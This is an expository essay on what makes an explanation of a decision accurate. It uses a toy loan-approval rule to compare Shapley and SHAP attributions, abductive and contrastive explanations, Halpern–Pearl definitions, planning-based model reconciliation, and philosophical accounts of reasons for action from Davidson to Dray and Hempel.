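According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), the result also often speeds up the search for the smallest abductive explanation, because finding the contrastive explanations and then their smallest hitting set is quicker than searching directly. But a listener can derive one kind of explanation from the other only with a complete list. If Ben learns only that {D} is an abductive explanation, he can infer that any successful change must include his default, but not that he must change something else as well.

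### Shares of credit

A popular way to measure how much each fact counted comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. It requires a number v(S) for each set of entries S, representing their combined effect. Take a file that has the applicant's values for the entries in S and 0 for all other entries. Let v(S) be 1 if the lender would refuse this file and 0 if it would grant the loan. The all-zero file is the *baseline*.

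Now add the applicant's entries to the baseline one at a time, and give each entry credit for the change it makes when it joins. An entry's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders. For n entries, the Shapley value of entry i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of entries in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i.

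In Ana's case, the refusal comes once both H and U have been added. Each is the later of the two in half of the orders, so H and U each get a share of 1/2 and D gets 0. Ben has six orders to check.

| Order of joining | Entry that brings about the refusal |
|---|---|
| H, U, D | U |
| U, H, D | H |
| H, D, U | D |
| U, D, H | D |
| D, H, U | D |
| D, U, H | D |

His shares are therefore 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The 2/3 means only that the default tips the decision in four of the six orders. Clearing the default alone would not change the decision, though he could easily conclude from the 2/3 that it would get him most of the way to a loan.

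The shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose an applicant whose entries are all 0 asks why the lender granted her the loan. Her file is identical to the baseline, so adding her entries changes nothing and each gets a share of 0, even though her lack of a default certainly mattered.

SHAP, a widely used tool, is designed to approximate Shapley values without relying on a single baseline file. Here v(S) is the model's average output over all cases that agree with the actual one on S. If the eight loan files are equally common, the exact values are as follows.

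| | H | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, all-zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ana, average over files | 7/24 | 7/24 | −5/24 |
| Ben, all-zero baseline | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Ben, average over files | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 |

With averages, the scores for each applicant add up to 3/8, the difference between a certain refusal and the 5/8 of all files that the lender refuses. Ana's lack of a default now has a score of −5/24, although it is irrelevant to her refusal. Someone who learned that Ana had no default would be less inclined to expect a refusal, because the lender refuses only 1/4 of files without one. The score correctly reflects this, but Ana would be wrong to take it as a measure of what her refusal depended on.

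### Credit for facts that made no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva have constructed cases in which this kind of score goes much further wrong. A small example appears in Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. A model has two inputs, A and B, and the actual case is A = 1, B = 1. With one choice of numbers, its outputs are:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
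| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scoring inputs by how much they change the average output can give all the credit to an irrelevant input. Suppose inputs A and B are both 1, and the output is 1 whenever A is 1, whatever B is, so A is relevant and B is not. The average output is 3/4 overall, 1 when A is 1, and 5/4 when B is 1. Each input's score is the average change from fixing it first and fixing it second. Fixing A first raises the average output by 1/4, and fixing it second lowers it from 5/4 to 1, so A scores 0. Fixing B first raises the average output by 1/2, and fixing it second changes nothing, so B scores 1/4.

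One of Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers has four inputs. The two relevant ones both score 0, while the two irrelevant ones score −0.042 and −0.208. Huang and Marques-Silva got these scores by choosing the classifier's outputs for cases unlike the actual one so that the averages shifted in the desired direction. Those outputs change the scores but don't affect whether the relevant inputs guarantee the verdict.

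Artificial models like these are enough to show that a score of 0 doesn't by itself mean a fact was irrelevant, but they don't show how often trained models behave this way. Critics could also object that it makes little sense to average over classes that aren't really numbers. Marques-Silva and his co-authors answer that objection with examples in which the output is an actual quantity.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the choice of v rather than Shapley's way of averaging. In one of their repairs, v(S) is 1 if the facts in S guarantee the verdict and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from Shapley and Shubik's 1954 index of voting power, which credits voters for turning losing coalitions into winning ones. Adding an irrelevant fact never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so such a fact always scores 0.

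For Ana and Ben, the repaired scores equal the shares from the all-zero baseline. A 0 never counts against an applicant, so if the lender refuses a file with the remaining entries set to 0, it also refuses the file with any other values in those entries. The repair does change the scores for the applicant with the clean file. Her lack of a default gets 2/3 of the credit for the loan, and her longer history and low card use get 1/6 each, which is more sensible than three zeros.

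Checking sufficiency many times is slow for large models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues estimate the repaired scores from a random selection of orders and test sufficiency only against a sample of cases. They acknowledge that the result is accurate to the data but may not be to the model. For example, if the sample contains no applicant with high card use, a longer history and no default, high card use will look sufficient for Ana's refusal.

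They also compared their estimates with SHAP's on several standard datasets, using the same samples for both, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings of the most important inputs. So the choice of v matters for trained models as well as invented ones. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is better, because it measures SHAP against the definition its critics prefer.

### What a score cannot reveal

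Another group has proved limits that apply to a whole class of scoring methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output in the actual case and its average output over a baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model only adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

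SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case.

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chance of a loan, and she has to choose between these two hypotheses using only the scores. Under the theorem's assumptions, no test she could use has a better guarantee than random guessing. A test's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that she correctly keeps it. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that she correctly rejects the first. The two add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves with 1/2 for each.

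The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood she is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough that, whatever behaviour she asks about, some of them behave that way near her case and have suitable shapes, made of straight pieces, further away. Neural networks of reasonable size can meet this condition. The loan rule is not covered by the theorem because its three entries are yes/no and cannot vary continuously.

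A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. By completeness, the input's score is the output in the actual case minus the average output, so it doesn't depend on whether the output is rising or falling at that point. Near the applicant's income, one model's output can rise with income while another's falls. If both models give her the same output, and their outputs at incomes far from hers make their averages equal, income gets the same score in both. Bilodeau and his co-authors extend this to models with many inputs.

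In one study of clinical trials, researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a value near zero doesn't imply this.

A test that fails on strange models could still work on ordinary ones, so "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" reports experiments on ten neural networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at telling whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images they were also no better than guessing.

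Despite the theorem, all of these methods describe a linear model correctly, and the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input) reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't cover the repaired Shapley scores, because they always add up to 1 and so aren't complete in the required sense. But Ben's 2/3 shows that they still aren't a guide to single changes.

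It is also possible to ask the model directly by changing the input and seeing what happens. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in an input, and we want to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. With n random queries, one can detect it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. If L is 1, δ is 5 per cent and ε is 1 per cent, five queries give a probability of about 92 per cent. But the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, and for ten inputs Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. For the lender this method amounts to submitting altered copies of a file, and eight files settle every question about the rule.

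### The price of a guarantee

Abductive explanations avoid the problems with scores because each one is a definite claim about every possible case. But guaranteeing the verdict may require more facts than a person can take in. One response is to require only that the facts make the verdict probable enough. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) studies these explanations and their contrastive counterparts, which are changes that reverse the verdict with high enough probability.

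If all eight loan files are equally common, the lender refuses three-quarters of applicants with high card use. With a threshold of 70 per cent, Ana's card use would explain her refusal without any mention of her history. But this shorter explanation falls below the threshold once we add that Ana has no default, because the lender refuses only half of applicants with high card use and no default. The three-quarters figure also depends on who applies. If most people with high card use had long histories and no defaults, the lender would grant most of them loans.

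Another drawback is computing time. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) note in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that testing whether a set of facts is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, so, as with actual causes, it can be slow for large models. But fast methods can find a single explanation for decision trees and for models like the loan rule, in which raising an input never lowers the output. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can compute all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree in polynomial time, though not all the abductive ones. Explaining random forests is hard in theory, but modern solvers can often do it.

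Explanations that guarantee the verdict remain difficult to produce for large neural networks. Researchers have recently made progress with *distance-restricted* explanations, which guarantee the verdict only for cases within a chosen distance of the actual one. An explainer who leaves out this restriction makes a false claim.

Combinations of facts that can't occur create a further difficulty. Suppose the credit bureau marks everyone with a short history as having high card use. Then no real file has H = 1 and U = 0, and among the files that can exist, Ana's short history is enough to guarantee a refusal. Ignoring impossible files seems reasonable, since no applicant will ever submit one.

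But ignoring them can produce explanations that cite facts the decider never used. Suppose files also record bankruptcies, which the lender doesn't read, and that everyone with a bankruptcy has a recent default. Every possible file with a bankruptcy is then refused, so the bankruptcy counts as an abductive explanation. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and show that a single decision can have exponentially many of them. To remove them, they compare the possible cases each explanation covers. If some people default without going bankrupt, the default covers every file that the bankruptcy covers and more, so the bankruptcy no longer counts as an explanation.

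This works only if some files show one fact without the other. If the applicants who defaulted were the same ones who went bankrupt, both facts would cover the same files, and both would be explanations by Cooper and Amgoud's definition. To find out which fact the lender used, someone would have to submit a file that no real applicant could have, or look at how the lender reads the files.

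## The question asked and what the listener already knows

So far Ana's question has been why the lender refused her the loan rather than granting it, but she might mean something else. Suppose her friend Carla, who has a longer credit history, equally high card use and no default, got the loan. Ana may want to know why the lender refused her but not Carla. Or she may have expected a smaller loan and want to know why the lender refused her outright instead of offering one.

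These questions have different answers. Ana's short history and her high card use each explain why she didn't get the loan, because she would have got it if either had been different. Only her history explains why the lender refused her rather than Carla, since Carla uses her cards just as much. Nothing in the file explains why the lender didn't offer her less, because this lender doesn't make smaller offers and no change to the file would have led to one. So "because of your card use" correctly answers only the first question.

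In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a test for answers to contrastive questions, called the difference condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the case where Q did not happen. Ana's short history passes because it helped cause her refusal and Carla's file shows nothing like it, but Ana's card use fails. The condition also makes sense of the paresis case. If Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't, and only Jones had syphilis, the syphilis explains the difference, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. It would not explain why Jones has paresis rather than another patient with untreated syphilis.

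An explanation can meet the condition and still mislead. Under the 2005 definition, Ben's default was one cause of his refusal. Carla has no default, so Ben's default can explain why the lender refused him rather than her. But Ben would not get the loan even without the default, because his history is also shorter than Carla's.

Philosophers disagree about whether contrasts are necessary. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that, properly understood, the contrastive reading of "why P?" and the older reading, which asks only about P, are equivalent. One could try to show this by treating "the lender refused Ana and not Carla" as a single compound fact to explain. But Ana asked only about the difference between the two files, and a full explanation of the compound fact would also say why her file was enough for a refusal, which would include her card use.

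### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

The best-known theory of this kind comes from van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*. He holds that an explanation is not an argument or a list of propositions but an answer to a why-question. Such a question has three parts:

- The *topic* is the fact that the asker wants explained, such as the lender's refusal of Ana.
- The *contrast class* contains the topic and its alternatives.
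- The *relevance relation* determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. The asker may want a cause, for example, or a purpose.

An answer has the form "the topic, in contrast to the alternatives, because A". It is true only if the topic is true, the alternatives are false, A is true, and A stands in the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class. If Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than Ben, but the lender refused them both, no answer can be true, and the right response is to tell her that it also refused Ben.

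*The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) discusses two traditional problems that van Fraassen's theory addresses, the rejection of questions and the asymmetry between the flagpole and its shadow. Van Fraassen approaches the asymmetry with a story. The host of a country house tells a guest why his tower is so tall, and the housekeeper later gives the guest a different account. She says that the host killed a woman he loved, and built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. In that context, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. But the tower is tall because the host wanted such a shadow, and he wanted it before he built the tower, so the story gives no reason to think that effects can explain their causes.

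Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen places no limit on the relevance relation, which lets any truth explain any other. For example, suppose a lender refused Ana, who was born in March. Someone could define a relation that holds only between her birth in March and the lender's refusal. If they then ask, with this relation in mind, why the lender refused her, "because she was born in March" is the one correct answer. Kitcher and Salmon's own example is an astrologer who explains the date of John F. Kennedy's death by the positions of the stars and planets at his birth.

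Van Fraassen also grades answers, partly by how strongly they favour the fact being explained over its alternatives. This doesn't solve the problem, because a second lender's refusal under the same rule would favour the first lender's refusal as strongly as anything could, but it wouldn't explain that refusal.

Van Fraassen could restrict the relevance relation, but Kitcher and Salmon argue that he would then have to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting what we observe, which his philosophy of science denies. Cani replies that the objection misunderstands the role of context, because people don't make up a relevance relation each time they ask a question. On van Fraassen's account, the accepted science determines which factors could be relevant, and the context selects among them. This excludes astrology for most of us, but not among people who all accept it.

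When we ask for an explanation of a decision, we want to know what brought it about, so the relevance relation has to be causal. People can accept that restriction without sharing van Fraassen's view of science. The asker still chooses the contrast, and she can also choose which causes she wants to hear about, such as the entries in the file or the policy that made them matter.

### Explanation as news

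An answer to the right question can still be useless if the listener already knows it. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. A listener who knows about his job but not the dangers of asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while one who already knows the dangers needs to hear about his job.

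They represent what the listener knows by a set K of contexts that she considers possible. If she knows the lender's rule and knows that it refused Ana, but hasn't seen the file, K contains the five files that the lender refuses. A fact or set of facts X = x is an explanation of an outcome, relative to K, if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The outcome occurs in every context in K.
- **EX2.** In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a cause of the outcome, except that it may include unnecessary parts.
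- **EX3.** X = x is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x is false in some contexts in K and true in others. The listener doesn't already know it, and she hasn't ruled it out.

"Recent default" meets all four conditions. It is true in four of the five files, and in each of those the default is an actual cause of the refusal under the 2005 definition. "Short history and high card use" also meets all four conditions. "High card use" alone does not, because one of the five files has high card use, a longer history and a default, and in that file the card use made no difference.

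Suppose the listener also knows that Ana has a short history. That file is then no longer in K, and "high card use" is an explanation by itself. So the clerk who mentioned only Ana's card use gave this listener a complete explanation, though it would be incomplete for somebody who didn't know about the history. If the listener knows the rule and the whole file, nothing can meet EX4, so on this definition there is no explanation to give her.

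Halpern later revised the definition. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, state the new version as follows:

- **EX1(a).** In every context in K where X = x and the outcome both hold, at least one fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of the outcome. The rest of that cause may lie outside X = x.
- **EX1(b).** In every context in K, setting X to x brings about the outcome.
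- **EX2.** X = x is minimal.
- **EX3.** X = x and the outcome both hold in some context in K.
- **EX4.** The explanation is *nontrivial* if the outcome also occurs in some context in K where X = x is false.

The main addition is EX1(b), which requires the cited facts to be enough for the outcome. K may now include files that the lender would have granted, and the facts must guarantee a refusal in those files too. EX1(a) is needed because Halpern's 2015 definition often makes a fact only part of a cause, as it does with Ben's default. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe three voters, any one of whom can elect a candidate. If two of them vote for her, only their two votes together are a cause of her victory, but either vote should still count as an explanation.

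If the listener knows the rule but not the file, the original and revised definitions give the same two explanations of Ana's refusal. For a listener who knows everything, the original gives no explanation, while the revised definition gives a trivial one.

The definition may change again. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adapts the original definition to questions with a contrast by replacing actual causes with contrastive causes. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, point out that Halpern has since revised that definition, and that Borner has proposed a third version because Halpern's revision may also give counterintuitive results.

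### Better and worse explanations

We often accept explanations that don't quite meet these conditions. Halpern and Pearl discuss another of Gärdenfors's examples, in which Victoria has a tan and has been on holiday in the Canary Islands. The holiday may not have caused the tan, because it might have been cloudy there and she might have gone to a tanning salon. The holiday is therefore only a *partial explanation*. Its *goodness* is the probability that the holiday caused the tan, given that she went and has a tan. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it was sunny, the goodness is 0.9.

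*Explanatory power* uses the listener's probabilities from before she learned of the outcome. Writing Pr⁻ for these earlier probabilities and Pr for the later ones, we have:

goodness = Pr(X = x caused the outcome | X = x)

explanatory power = Pr⁻(X = x caused the outcome | X = x)

Oxygen can be a very good partial explanation of a forest fire, since the fire would normally have been impossible without it. But it has little explanatory power, because there is usually oxygen and no fire. Gärdenfors measured explanatory power by how probable the outcome is given the explanation, so a falling barometer would explain rain very well. On Halpern and Pearl's measure, the falling barometer has a power of 0 because it never causes rain.

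Suppose the listener considered all eight files equally likely before hearing about Ana's refusal. The table uses the original definition. Its second-to-last column gives the probability of each explanation once the listener knows of the refusal, and its last column shows whether the explanation is true of Ana.

| Explanation | Goodness | Explanatory power | Probability | True of Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
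| Recent default | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | no |
| Short history and high card use | 1 | 1 | 2/5 | yes |
| High card use | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | yes |

The false explanation does at least as well as the others on every measure. It is also twice as probable as the correct one, so a sensible listener who had to guess would choose it.

The choice of K and its probabilities also matters a lot when an outcome is common. Chockler and Halpern imagine a program that looks for brain tumours in scans. Almost no one in an ordinary population has a tumour, so the value of a single pixel could score highly as an explanation of "no tumour". They recommend using probabilities based on patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring scores very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

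### Adding truth

Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that their definition allows false explanations. They say that we usually expect an explanation to be true in the actual world, and that this requirement is easy to add. To add it, one includes the actual context in the definition and requires X = x to hold in that context. "Recent default" then no longer explains Ana's refusal.

They also require that the actual context belong to K, so the listener's beliefs must not exclude the truth. Accuracy can depend on this too. Suppose an applicant named Dev has high card use, a longer history and a recent default. A listener who knows the rule wrongly believes that his history is short. Relative to what she believes, "high card use" explains why he was refused. His card use really is high, but it played no part in the refusal, because with a longer history it didn't count against him. The cited fact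 must therefore be true and also have caused the decision in the actual case.

Real applicants are more likely to know their own files than the lender's rule. Halpern and Pearl's general definition allows for this by letting K include different causal models as well as different contexts. An explanation then consists of causal information and facts. For Ana, the causal information would be that the lender refuses people with a short history and high card use. But EX4 as written excludes this explanation, because it requires the listener not to know the facts, and Ana knows her own history and card use. Halpern and Pearl's discussion of Mr Johansson suggests that they would want to allow it.

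A listener can even know the rule and the file without having worked out what follows from them. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) considers why 4373 is the sum of two squares. One explanation is that 4373 is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every such prime is the sum of two squares by Fermat's two-squares theorem. These facts are necessarily true, so on the usual definition the listener already knows them. Halpern instead lets K include impossible situations, such as one where 4373 isn't prime, as long as the listener hasn't ruled them out. The same approach would work for a lender that published a rule with thousands of conditions.

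### Correcting the listener's picture

Researchers in automated planning have studied how to explain a decision to a listener who is mistaken about the decider. In 2017 Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Yu Zhang and Subbarao Kambhampati proposed treating explanation as *model reconciliation*. A planner, such as a robot, has a model of what each action requires, what it does and how much time or other resources it uses, and chooses the plan that reaches its goal using the least. The listener has her own model of the robot. If she doesn't know that the robot can't drive safely with its arm out, a plan that has it tuck in its arm before driving off looks wasteful to her.

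On this approach, an explanation is a set E of corrections to the listener's model L. After the corrections, the robot's plan π should be the best one in her model too:

cost of π in L + E = lowest cost of any plan in L + E

The explainer looks for the smallest such set, which the researchers call a *minimally complete explanation*. It may leave many of the listener's other mistakes uncorrected, since someone who only needs to know why the robot tucked in its arm doesn't need a full description of the robot.

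We can apply the same idea to the lender by saying that its decision looks right when the rule and the file, as the listener understands them, lead to a refusal. Suppose she knows the rule but thinks Ana has a long history, low card use and no default. The smallest correction that would make the refusal look right is to tell her, falsely, that Ana has a recent default. The truth takes two corrections, one about the history and one about the card use. An explainer who cared only about making the decision look right with as few corrections as possible would therefore lie.

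Chakraborti and his colleagues rule this out by taking every correction from the planner's model. In Ana's case, the available corrections are that her history is short and that her card use is high. Neither is enough alone, so the explainer must give both. This condition does not depend on what would satisfy the listener, who would have found the false correction just as convincing.

The condition also assumes that the explainer knows how the decider works. This is reasonable for a planner that explains its own plan using the model it planned with. But a clerk who misremembers the lender's rule could follow the same procedure and unknowingly tell Ana something false.

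A true correction can also make the decision look right for the wrong reason. Suppose the listener thinks that the lender refuses anyone with high card use or a default, and that Ana's file is clean. If she is told that Ana's card use is high, the refusal looks right to her. When she then learns the real rule, the refusal looks wrong again, because she still believes that Ana has a long history. Chakraborti and his colleagues also define a stronger kind of explanation, which no further true correction can undo. In this example, the smallest such explanation is that Ana has both a short history and high card use. It is longer than the first correction, but the listener won't have to take back her conclusion when she learns more.

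### What the listener can't change

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, would give the listener a larger role. They point out that someone who asks why a car is red might want to hear about wavelengths of light, the owner's favourite colour or what the dealer had in stock. In their view, a reason counts as a practical explanation if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the listener act in a more informed way and is at least approximately true.

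The first two requirements depend on the listener. Her purpose determines which contrast matters, and her knowledge determines which causes the explanation needs to mention. Her prior beliefs also affect how much the decision surprises her and how much an explanation helps.

An explanation is approximately true only if it is close to a fact about the decider, whatever the listener finds relevant. A listener who has never seen Ana's file may find "recent default" relevant and think they can act on it. But Ana has no default, so the explanation isn't approximately true in any useful sense, and helping her try to clear one won't bring her any closer to a loan.

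If we state the contrast in full, we can judge an explanation's accuracy largely without settling whether the listener's choice of contrast affects its truth. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) describes and disputes the view that an explanation's truth depends on what the context makes relevant and which contrast it selects. "The lender refused Ana rather than Carla because Ana's history is shorter" is true because of the two files and the lender's rule, whoever hears it. If a clerk says only "it was your card use", he may have in mind the correct answer to a different question. But Ana asked about Carla, and she will probably conclude that Carla uses her cards less.

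## The reason the agent acted on

So far the explanation of Ana's refusal has come from her file and the lender's rule. But suppose a loan officer handles her application, notices that she shares a surname with a family he dislikes, and refuses her for that. He then writes to her that he refused her for her short credit history and high card use. Both facts are in her file, and an officer who followed the rule would have refused her too. His explanation is still inaccurate, because he did not act on the reason he gives.

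### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three things that people call reasons. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which the agent acted. An *explanatory reason* is a fact that explains why the agent acted, whether or not he took it into account.

Othello's case shows the difference between normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. He kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so he would have no normative reason to kill her even if infidelity could be one. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. But infidelity that never happened can't explain anything, so the explanatory reason is that he believed she was unfaithful.

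A good reason can also exist without moving the agent. Suppose a sugar tax would reduce child obesity, but a corrupt Chancellor introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Like the officer who refuses Ana, she does something that a good reason supports, but for a different reason.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a motivating reason is. Many used to think it was a mental state, such as a belief or a desire. One objection is that when Othello decides to kill Desdemona, he thinks about her supposed infidelity, not about his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason, and that good reasons are facts, which mental states are not. Some philosophers conclude that only facts can be reasons, so Othello, whose belief was false, had merely an apparent one. Others allow false propositions to be reasons. Peter Unger objects that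 we contradict ourselves if we say that someone's reason for hurrying was that the shop was about to close, but that it wasn't about to close.

An explainer can avoid this dispute by saying what the agent believed, but that wording can be ambiguous. Suppose a man believes that the security services are pursuing him. If he flees the country, his reason is that they are pursuing him. If he goes to see his doctor, as in an example of John Hyman's, his reason is that he has this belief, which worries him. "Because he believed the security services were pursuing him" is true in both cases, so a listener can't tell from it which reason he acted on.

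An agent can also act on a true belief without acting on the fact that makes it true. Someone sees a stopped clock that shows five and leaves for an appointment, and it happens to be five. Hyman and others argue that people must know a fact to be guided by it, so on their view this person was not guided by the fact that it was five. Dustin Locke disagrees. He imagines a driver in an area full of fake barns who heads for the one real barn. Most philosophers would deny that the driver knows it is a barn, but Locke thinks the driver is still guided by the fact that it is one. A simpler version of the problem could arise for the lender. If an officer opens another applicant's file by mistake, sees a default there and refuses Ben, who has also defaulted, then Ben's own default had no influence on the decision.

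### Davidson's argument

*Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) reprints the 1963 essay that did most to change their minds.

Davidson describes a reason for acting as a pair of attitudes. The agent has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to perform them or thinking them a duty, and believes that this action is of that kind. The pair explains the action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, the officer may send a competitor a new customer by refusing Ana, but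 his dislike of her family explains only why he refused her.

Someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, someone turns on the television because she is lonely. She would also like to watch her favourite show, but that isn't why she turns it on.

The officer also wants to follow the rule and believes that refusing Ana would follow it. These attitudes support the refusal equally well whether or not he acts on them, so the difference between a reason he merely has and the reason he acts on can't be how well it supports the refusal. Davidson concludes that the reason he acts on is the one that causes the refusal. The officer acted on his dislike of the family because that dislike, not his wish to follow the rule, caused him to refuse.

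Davidson argues that, "failing a satisfactory alternative", only a causal account promises to explain what "because" means when we give someone's reasons. He doesn't claim that this proves reasons are causes, and an opponent could answer him by supplying an alternative account. Many opponents argued instead that reasons were the wrong sort of thing to be causes.

One argument against treating reasons as causes was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas wanting to turn on a light is connected in meaning to turning it on. Davidson replies that logical connections hold between descriptions, not between events. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by definition, but A still caused B.

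Another argument relied on the idea that causes fall under general laws. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out that if someone does something because of a threat, it doesn't follow that he would do it again in the same circumstances. Davidson replies that we can see a rock break a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in quite different terms. For example, if one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 and another reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13, the law connecting the two events wouldn't mention page numbers. So an explainer can be right that the officer's dislike caused the refusal without knowing any law about disliked surnames.

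Opponents also pointed out that people usually know their own reasons without gathering evidence, which doesn't seem to be how we learn about causes. Davidson agrees that we rarely need evidence, but he denies that we are infallible. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive caused the poisoning.

### Causing an action in the right way

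Even if reasons are causes, an explanation can give a reason that caused the action and still be inaccurate. Davidson himself provides an example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. They would have been a reason for letting go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

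A loan officer who means to follow the rule might see Ana's card use and realise that the rule requires a refusal. He hates disappointing people, so his hand shakes and he clicks "refuse" by accident before he has decided to. If her card use had been lower, he would have stayed calm and granted the loan. Her card use therefore passes the but-for test, but it was not his reason for clicking the button.

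So an agent's attitudes must cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have tried to say what the right way is. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned they would take. He wanted to handle cases like Daniel Bennett's, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man had reasoned that the bullet would kill the victim, so we hesitate to say he killed him intentionally.

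Armstrong's proposal doesn't help with the climber, because the problem there lies in how his attitudes cause his own movement. Requiring that his desire and belief first cause him to want to loosen his hold doesn't solve it either, because that want might also unnerve him. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

Later philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke, have proposed that the action must depend closely on the content of the agent's reasons. When a climber lets out rope on purpose, the amount depends on how much he means to let out. If he lets go because he is nervous, the details of his plan make no difference. The proposal seems right for skilled movements but is harder to apply to an officer who can only click one of two buttons.

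### Showing that the action made sense

William Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), denied that historians need general laws to explain what people did. He thought a historian could explain an action by showing that it was the thing to do, given what the agent believed and wanted to achieve. The beliefs may be false. If a general retreats from an army that doesn't exist, we can understand why once we learn that his scouts had reported one.

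Hempel replied that this shows only what a rational agent would have done in the general's place. The general might not have been rational that day, or might have retreated out of panic. Hempel therefore added two premises, one about what rational agents do in such circumstances and one stating that the general was rational. These premises turn the explanation into an argument, as his model requires.

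Davidson agreed with Hempel that reasons are causes, but he didn't think the extra premises helped much. If rationality is a trait that some people lack, then the explanation doesn't cover those people, who also act for reasons, though often bad ones. If "rational" means only that the agent acted on these particular beliefs and desires, nobody can test the premise separately from the explanation.

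The officer who refuses Ana because of her surname is a problem for both Dray and Hempel. Given his belief about her file and his aim of following the rule, refusing her was the thing to do. He may also be a rational man who would have refused anyone else with the same entries. Hempel's premises could then be true and the refusal would follow from them, even though the officer didn't refuse her because of the rule. As with the hexed salt, the argument is valid but includes a factor that played no part in the outcome.

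Replacing Hempel's premises with a statistical law wouldn't help. Davidson points out that people have reasons for far more actions than they ever perform, so a given reason rarely leads to an action. His example is Ada, who presses 7, 2, 9 and the cube root key on her calculator because she wants the cube root of 729 and believes those keys will give it. Her desire and belief explain this much better than any statistic about how often people act on such attitudes. Davidson thinks this is because they caused her to press the keys.

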